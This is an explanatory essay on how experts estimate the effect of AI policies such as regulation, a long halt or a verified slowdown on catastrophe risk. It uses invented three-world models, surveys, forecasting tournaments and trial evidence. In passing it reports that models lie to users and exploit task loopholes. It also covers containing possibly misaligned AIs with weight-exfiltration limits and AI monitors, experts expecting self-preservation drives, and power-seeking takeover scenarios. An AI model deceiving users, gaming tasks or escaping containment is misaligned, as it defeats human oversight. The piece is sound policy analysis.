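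The share of experts who expect a rise may not reflect all of their doubt about the pause. In the last row of the table, for example, every expert might think the pause had a 60% chance of lowering the risk to 12% and a 40% chance of raising it to 26%. Each would then answer 17.6%, and the survey would count none of them as expecting a rise. To detect this doubt, researchers would have to ask each expert how likely the pause is to raise the risk, as well as how much they expect the risk to change.

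## How does the difficulty of alignment change what policy can achieve?

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Nobody knows how hard this will be for AI much more capable than people, and what people believe about it strongly affects what they expect from policy. Someone who thinks alignment is moderately difficult may expect regulation to prevent many catastrophes, because it would make companies do safety work they might otherwise skip. The same regulation may seem likely to achieve little to someone who thinks alignment is very hard, and they may think only a long halt would help much.

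*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* presents a scale from very easy to impossible, based on a description by Chris Olah of Anthropic. At the lowest levels, existing training methods are enough. In the middle, developers need techniques that are still experimental, such as tools for inspecting a model's internals. At the top, they need fundamentally new methods, or no method works.

### A model with three worlds

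In this invented model, alignment is easy, middling or hard, and a government can introduce moderate regulation such as mandatory testing.

| Alignment is… | Risk of catastrophe without regulation | Risk with regulation | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 1% | 1 |
| Middling | 30% | 12% | 18 |
| Hard | 90% | 85% | 5 |

Regulation helps most if alignment is moderately difficult, when solutions exist but a company in a hurry might not use them. It helps less if alignment is easy, because most companies would succeed anyway, or if it is hard, because regulators would have no known solution to require.

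Now suppose three groups accept every figure in that table and disagree only about which world they live in.

| Group | Chance of easy / middling / hard | Risk without regulation | Risk with regulation | Fall in points | Fall as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 70% / 25% / 5% | 13.4% | 7.95% | 5.45 | 41% |
| Middle group | 20% / 60% / 20% | 36.4% | 24.4% | 12 | 33% |
| Pessimists | 5% / 15% / 80% | 76.6% | 69.85% | 6.75 | 9% |

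The pessimists' fall, for example, is the average of the falls in the three worlds, weighted by how likely they think each world is:

5% × 1 + 15% × 18 + 80% × 5 = 6.75 points

The pessimists start with the highest baseline risk, but they expect regulation to reduce it by less than the middle group does. They think alignment is hard, which is why they both rate the risk as high and expect regulation to fail. A survey that published only the percentage-point reductions would make the optimists and pessimists look similar, even though the optimists think there is little risk to remove and the pessimists think regulation can't remove it.

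Suppose a long halt would lower the risk in the hard world to 40%, because it would give researchers decades to find new methods. Suppose also that it would work as well as regulation in the other two worlds.

| Group | Fall from regulation | Fall from a long halt | Extra fall from the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 5.45 | 7.7 | 2.25 |
| Middle group | 12 | 21 | 9 |
| Pessimists | 6.75 | 42.75 | 36 |

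The pessimists now expect by far the largest fall in risk. The halt also narrows the range of the groups' risk estimates, from 13–77% with no policy to 6–34%. *AI 2040* likewise reports much more disagreement among its authors about the risk in a race than under a verified slowdown.

A halt could also create dangers, such as a war over enforcement. If these added 3 percentage points to the risk however hard alignment is, the optimists would expect less risk with regulation alone. But the halt's extra benefit is 45 points multiplied by the chance that alignment is hard, so anyone who put that chance above about 7% would still expect less risk with the halt. On these figures, a person can favour a halt on safety grounds while thinking that alignment is probably not hard.

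### The case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, takes a position close to the pessimists'. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from its Technical Governance Team call a halt "the only acceptable mitigation" for the risks of misalignment and AI takeover.

Under their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 computing operations, and training runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the upper limit. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, which could otherwise make AI more capable without more computing power. These restrictions might last for decades.

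Scher and colleagues reject licensing and tight regulation as alternatives because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. As evidence that alignment is hard, they point out that developers have not solved easier problems. People can still jailbreak leading models, and models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks. The hardest problems may appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

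Neither this proposal nor the team's earlier report quantifies how much a halt would lower the risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) instead rates each of four dangers as low, medium or high in each of four scenarios.

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
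| US government project to build superintelligence first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the two researchers' own judgements. None of the four scenarios involves a country with strict licensing and testing, so the table doesn't show how far the researchers think strict domestic rules could close the gap between light regulation and a halt. But they write that making any path without a halt substantially safer would be difficult. They also say their plans would change if certain assumptions turned out to be badly wrong, including their assumption about how difficult alignment is.

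Scher and colleagues also argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks in industries such as nuclear power. This is a strong argument for acting, but it doesn't show that a less drastic policy would fail. The optimists in the model start with a risk above 10%, and for them regulation achieves about 70% of the risk reduction that a halt would. To prefer the halt, they would need to care a great deal about the remaining 2 percentage points or doubt that regulation would work as well as the model assumes.

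Uncertainty about alignment also affects how long a halt should last. Scher and colleagues say a pause of about five years "might reduce risk substantially" but might not be enough. They would therefore prepare for a long halt, which world leaders could end early if alignment proved easier than expected.

Barnett and Scher's immediate request is more modest. They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology to stop dangerous AI development everywhere if they decide to. In the model, suppose governments regulate now, build the off switch, and have a 50% chance of recognising a hard world in time to halt. For the middle group, that adds 4.5 points to the 12 from regulation:

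20% × 50% × 45 = 4.5 points

The benefit depends on governments recognising the danger in time. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments can count on doing so, because researchers cannot reliably predict when AI will gain dangerous capabilities. Partly for this reason, they want the halt to start early.

### Using AI to solve alignment

People who agree that alignment is hard can still disagree about a halt. For example, the AI Futures Project's verified slowdown would delay superintelligence only until 2040.

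In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander argues against going much slower mainly because the deal might collapse, as the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did within a few years. Secret projects and other threats, such as pandemics, also make a very long delay risky.

The plan is to get more out of each year by having AI systems as capable as top human experts work on alignment. Since those systems might be misaligned, their operators would keep them in secure data centres, with outside connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Alexander doesn't expect these precautions to contain a superintelligence, but thinks they could contain AI at the level of a human expert.

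Scher and colleagues think the first such systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. They also doubt that people could be confident of getting honest work from systems that might be misaligned. The two sides therefore disagree about whether people could contain an AI capable enough to solve alignment.

Two people who are both certain that alignment is hard can still prefer different policies. Suppose, in the model, that a slowdown lowers the hard-world risk to 40% if AI systems solve alignment, and a halt lowers it to 40% if it lasts long enough for human researchers to solve it. If either plan fails, the risk is 85%. Someone who gives the slowdown a 50% chance of success and the halt 30% should expect a risk of 62.5% with the slowdown and 71.5% with the halt. Someone who reverses the two chances should prefer the halt.

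One advocate of the slowdown wrote in an online discussion that such agreements had often broken down in their group's war games. The advocate thought the most important thing to know was how much each extra year would raise the chance of solving alignment, and said the group was trying to survey respected thinkers on this.

### If ordinary engineering is enough

Some people expect developers to find and fix alignment problems much as engineers fix faults in other machines. In the model, someone certain that alignment is easy expects either regulation or a halt to lower the risk by just 1 point. They could reasonably oppose the halt because it would require far greater sacrifices for the same benefit.

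Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has written that if alignment were easy, and developers only had to train away faults in behaviour that were easy to detect, he wouldn't expect them to fail. He added that failure would still be possible.

Regulation can reduce risk more when alignment is easy if the main danger is that companies won't bother to align their AI. One critic's rough guess was a 10% risk of extinction from misaligned AI even if alignment is easy and the methods that work on weaker AI also work on superintelligence. A company might know how to align its AI but skip the work for fear that a competitor would get there first. If the model's risk when alignment is easy were 10% and regulation halved it, the optimists would expect regulation to lower the overall risk by 8.25 percentage points instead of 5.45.

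### Why difficulty doesn't settle the total

The model assumes that a hard alignment problem means a 90% risk of catastrophe. Many people would reject that assumption. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review a report by Carlsmith on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith at the time, funded the review. Carlsmith's argument has six steps, and the probability of each step is conditional on the earlier steps being true.

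| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI that plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment is hard | 40% | 58% |
| AI systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
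| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought alignment was more likely to be hard than Carlsmith did, but their overall estimate of the risk was a fifth as high as his. If Carlsmith had used their 58% chance that alignment is hard and kept his other figures, his estimate would have risen from about 5% to 7.5%. If he had instead replaced only his chance of disempowerment with theirs, his estimate would have fallen to about 0.6%.

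Multiplying the probabilities of the last three steps gives the risk once people have built such AI and alignment has proved hard, which is about 25% on Carlsmith's figures and 0.5% on the superforecasters'. On the superforecasters' figures, even a halt that eliminated this risk would lower it by only half a percentage point, compared with 50 points in the model. The superforecasters may have expected people to notice and correct failures before AI could take over, perhaps with the help of new policies.

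Multiplying the superforecasters' six figures gives 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. People can underestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge each step separately, and multiplying medians can mislead. The last step also depends partly on values, since forecasters had to judge how bad it would be for humanity to lose power for good. The superforecasters separately gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Carlsmith lowered his own estimate somewhat after the review and similar projects, but did not find the reviewers' written arguments very persuasive.

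### What surveys show

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* compares experts' beliefs about controlling AI with their views on how soon to build it. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Those who thought nobody should ever build AGI gave it an average of 1.8.

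Field found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people could control, and tended to want AGI sooner. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and put more weight on caution. This fits the idea that people who expect control to be easy see less reason for delay, but it could also be that people who want AGI are quicker to believe it will be safe. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and Field didn't ask them how much any policy would lower the risk.

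The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders compared respondents by when they expected AGI, but not by how hard they thought alignment would be. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards putting in fewer.

No published survey appears to have tested whether beliefs about alignment difficulty predict estimates of policy effects. Researchers could do so by asking each expert to estimate the chance of each world in the three-world model, and the risk in each world with and without a stated policy. Each expert would give nine answers for the first policy and three more for each additional one. If two experts then disagreed about licensing, researchers could see whether they disagreed about how hard alignment is or about what licences would achieve.

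## How far can these estimates be trusted?

Nobody can directly check an estimate of how much a policy changes the risk of catastrophe. If a government passes a licensing law, people will see what happens with the law but never what would have happened without it. Suppose two experts put the risk at 12% with licensing, but one puts it at 20% without licensing and the other at 13%. The first expects the law to lower the risk by 8 percentage points and the second by 1. If the law passes, their forecasts will get the same score whatever happens, because only the 12% forecast they share can be compared with the outcome.

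The evidence on reliability is therefore indirect. The most useful evidence comes from fields where researchers can run trials. Groups of experts in those fields predict fairly well which policies work best, but they tend to overestimate the policies' effects.

### The argument against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have no sound basis for their figures. Car insurers can estimate risks from past accidents, and researchers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have no similar events to count and no reliable theory to calculate from. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people could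 lose control of a superintelligence. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which they regard as a guess.

A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of tiny risks can be trusted, because ordinary scoring rules barely penalise exaggerating such risks. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave an answer below 1%, that forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

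They also think governments owe an explanation to people a policy would disadvantage, such as those who would lose access to open models. They favor policies that would help even if the risk from AI is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. That last point is also a claim about a policy's effect, and one reader of the essay objected that people who consider the forecasts unreliable should be unsure of it too.

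In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode, Ezra Karger said that people who make decisions about complex subjects rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. A legislator who rejects a pause as too costly has roughly judged how much risk it would remove. If the legislator writes that estimate down, other people can challenge it.

Karger accepts part of the criticism. He said policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number", and that US intelligence agencies made little use of accurate crowd forecasts partly because decision-makers wanted to see the reasoning. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already called forecasting tournaments a poor fit for the subject, partly because forecasters wait so long to learn how accurate they were.

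Decision-makers can't avoid estimating, but their need for estimates doesn't make the published ones accurate. Some decisions need less accuracy than others. Karger suggested that people who disagree tenfold about the risk might still agree on a policy such as making AI developers liable for harm. A cheap measure can be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, while a decades-long halt is much harder to justify without some confidence in the size of the risk.

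### Is a difference easier to estimate than a level?

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize estimates of how large the risk is. Their criticism is weaker against estimates of the percentage by which a policy would reduce that risk, because some errors cancel out. For example, an expert who exaggerates every AI risk tenfold can still be right that licensing would remove 40% of the risk.

Researchers can also find better evidence for relative reductions in risk than for absolute ones. NIST's tests show how often suppliers of synthetic DNA catch dangerous sequences, which helps researchers estimate what share of attacks screening might stop, but not how many attacks there will be.

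The criticism is stronger for absolute reductions, because errors in the baseline and in the relative reduction multiply. If an expert's baseline is ten times too high and they think the policy is twice as effective as it is, they will overestimate the absolute reduction twentyfold.

The baseline is also hard to define, because forecasters have to guess how much safety work would happen without a law before they can judge what the law would add. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies make AI more controllable partly because customers want products that do what they ask, so it is unrealistic to imagine AI becoming far more capable while nobody works on making it safer.

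### Scoring forecasts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the XPT's short-term forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that already have answers. Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three benchmark scores, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

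The participants also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended current trends. Taking the median of their answers improved accuracy considerably, but the median was still no more accurate than the rule that extended trends.

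These scores don't help much in choosing whose risk estimates to believe, because participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with how large they thought the long-term risks were. But the errors about AI progress, such as the biosecurity experts' virology forecast, which was about five years too late, matter for judging policies that take time to introduce. A law that needs five years to take effect looks more useful to someone who expects dangerous AI in ten years than to someone who expects it in three.

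### A trial with both worlds

A laboratory trial has tested a forecast closer in form to a policy estimate. In mid-2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to the internet alone or the internet and language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Because the assignment was random, the internet-only group shows roughly how the others would have done without the models.

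Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks. The table gives median forecasts. Its last column is the difference between two medians, so it only approximates the effect that the typical forecaster expected.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
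| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The superforecasters' median forecasts came closest, followed by those of the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The superforecasters' advantage over the virologists was also much larger when predicting the success rate in each condition than when predicting the difference between conditions. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in each condition, but the gap between their two medians was only 2 points larger than the superforecasters' gap.

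The forecasts imply that taking language models away from novices would have cut their success rate from 27% to 12%. But in the trial, novices without the models did about as well as those who had them. Only about nine people completed all three tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. Newer models may also help more.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the results and one another's forecasts. Their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak fell within a notably narrower range. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The new evidence may have brought their estimates closer together, but some forecasters may simply have moved towards the group's answers, which would narrow the range without necessarily making the estimates more accurate.

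### How wording changes the answer

The XPT's organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. They then gave the same people examples of unlikely events, such as the roughly one-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

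In a world of 8 billion people, a policy that halved a 5% risk of extinction would save 200 million lives on average, while one that halved a risk of 1 in 15 million would save about 270. The wording of the question could therefore affect a cost-benefit analysis far more than any likely disagreement about how well the policy works.

It isn't clear which answer is closer to the truth. When the researchers removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger thought these people might be badly calibrated, or might only have meant that the risk was very low. But examples can also make estimates more accurate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to one in 70,000, close to the true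 figure of about one in 50,000.

When Karger gave the interview in 2024, his team had not tried the second wording on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity in an online discussion of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected wording to affect these groups less than the public. The employee reasoned that most of the experts already had considered views and that superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect could be much smaller than it was for the public and still change the estimates a thousandfold.

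Relative reductions may be less sensitive to wording, since someone who gives a tiny probability of catastrophe without a policy will probably also give a tiny probability with it. Researchers could test this by asking half a panel for percentages and the other half for odds.

### How well experts predict what works

Economists and psychologists can check forecasts of a policy's effect by applying the policy to some people and not to others. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects, but their average forecast for a project still predicted the actual effect well. Expertise in the field did not make forecasters more accurate, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

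Groups are much better than individuals at choosing between policies. For *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, 863 academics predicted the results of experiments on policies such as psychotherapy and training in soft skills. Individual academics identified the better of two policies 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The average forecast of 30 academics was right 86% of the time.

Many of the AI studies had fewer than 30 people. The RAND panel had 24, the adversarial collaboration had 11 on each side, and only five or six people answered each question at the AI Pathways workshop. Averaging over a larger panel would reduce errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most of the panel share, such as a halo effect that makes every kind of regulation look useful.

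Psychologists have also compared forecasts with the results of megastudies. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines these as field experiments that test many treatments at once on one large sample. One megastudy assigned 61,293 members of a fitness chain to 53 programmes for encouraging exercise. Small rewards for returning after a missed workout raised weekly visits by up to 27%, according to *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*. Another megastudy tested 22 messages encouraging vaccination on nearly 700,000 Walmart patients.

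*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reanalysed forecasts from five studies, including those two megastudies. Behavioural scientists did no better than simple rules of thumb, and often did worse. They also systematically overestimated how well interventions would work. A plausible idea can fail completely. In a trial with 3.66 million patients, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024) found that adding free rides to reminders did not increase vaccination further (*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*).

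Experts tend to forecast more accurately than the general public. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues, 2026), 127 economists and 6,200 German households predicted the results of an experiment on education policy, and the economists were far more accurate. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages promoting masks. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects.

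There is also some evidence that expertise helps over longer periods. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did. But the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, and AI has been changing fast.

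If experts on catastrophe resemble the forecasters in these trials, their rankings of policies deserve more trust than their estimates of how much each policy would change the risk. For example, the nuclear experts ranked a crisis communications network above a treaty on weapons material, and that ranking is probably more reliable than their estimate that the network would cut the risk by 25%. The trials don't show how much to reduce such a figure, because none of them concerned a catastrophe. They also give little reason to trust experts about whether a pause would raise or lower the risk, because a pause could give a less careful country the lead in AI, and measures like vaccination reminders carry no similar danger.

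### Who answers and who pays

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. About 42% of the XPT's experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Of those who signed up, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers overestimate the risk because many joined the field believing that AI could change the world.

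A survey's result can depend heavily on who replies. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 specialists are worried about AI and think a law would lower the risk by 8 percentage points, while the other 800 think it would lower it by half a point. If 30% of the worried specialists and 5% of the others reply, the survey gets 60 worried replies and 40 from everyone else. The average estimate among the replies is then 5 points, compared with 2 points among all 1,000 specialists.

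| | All 1,000 specialists | The 100 who replied |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reduction | 2 points | 5 points |
| Median reduction | 0.5 points | 8 points |

Response rates are often low, such as about 10% in Field's survey and 3% among the experts invited to Karger and colleagues' economic survey. Inviting ten times as many people would not reduce any resulting bias if the response rates stayed the same. The bias could lower the estimated benefits of regulation as well as raise them, since some of the most worried people think alignment is so hard that ordinary regulation would achieve little.

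Many of the people who produce or fund these estimates also have views about the policies. Open Philanthropy paid for the adversarial collaboration, which asked about policy ideas from a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, and the Future of Life Institute helped run the AI Pathways workshop. Lifland and Christiano each estimated the effects of policies they were recommending. A sponsor or author can affect the results just by choosing which policies to ask about and what to compare them with.

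Sponsorship doesn't prove that an estimate is biased. Half of the participants in the adversarial collaboration were sceptics, and Open Philanthropy also funded the review in which superforecasters put the risk at a fifth of what its own employee had estimated. If supporters and opponents of a policy agreed on the wording of a survey before anyone answered it, both sides would find it harder to dismiss the results.
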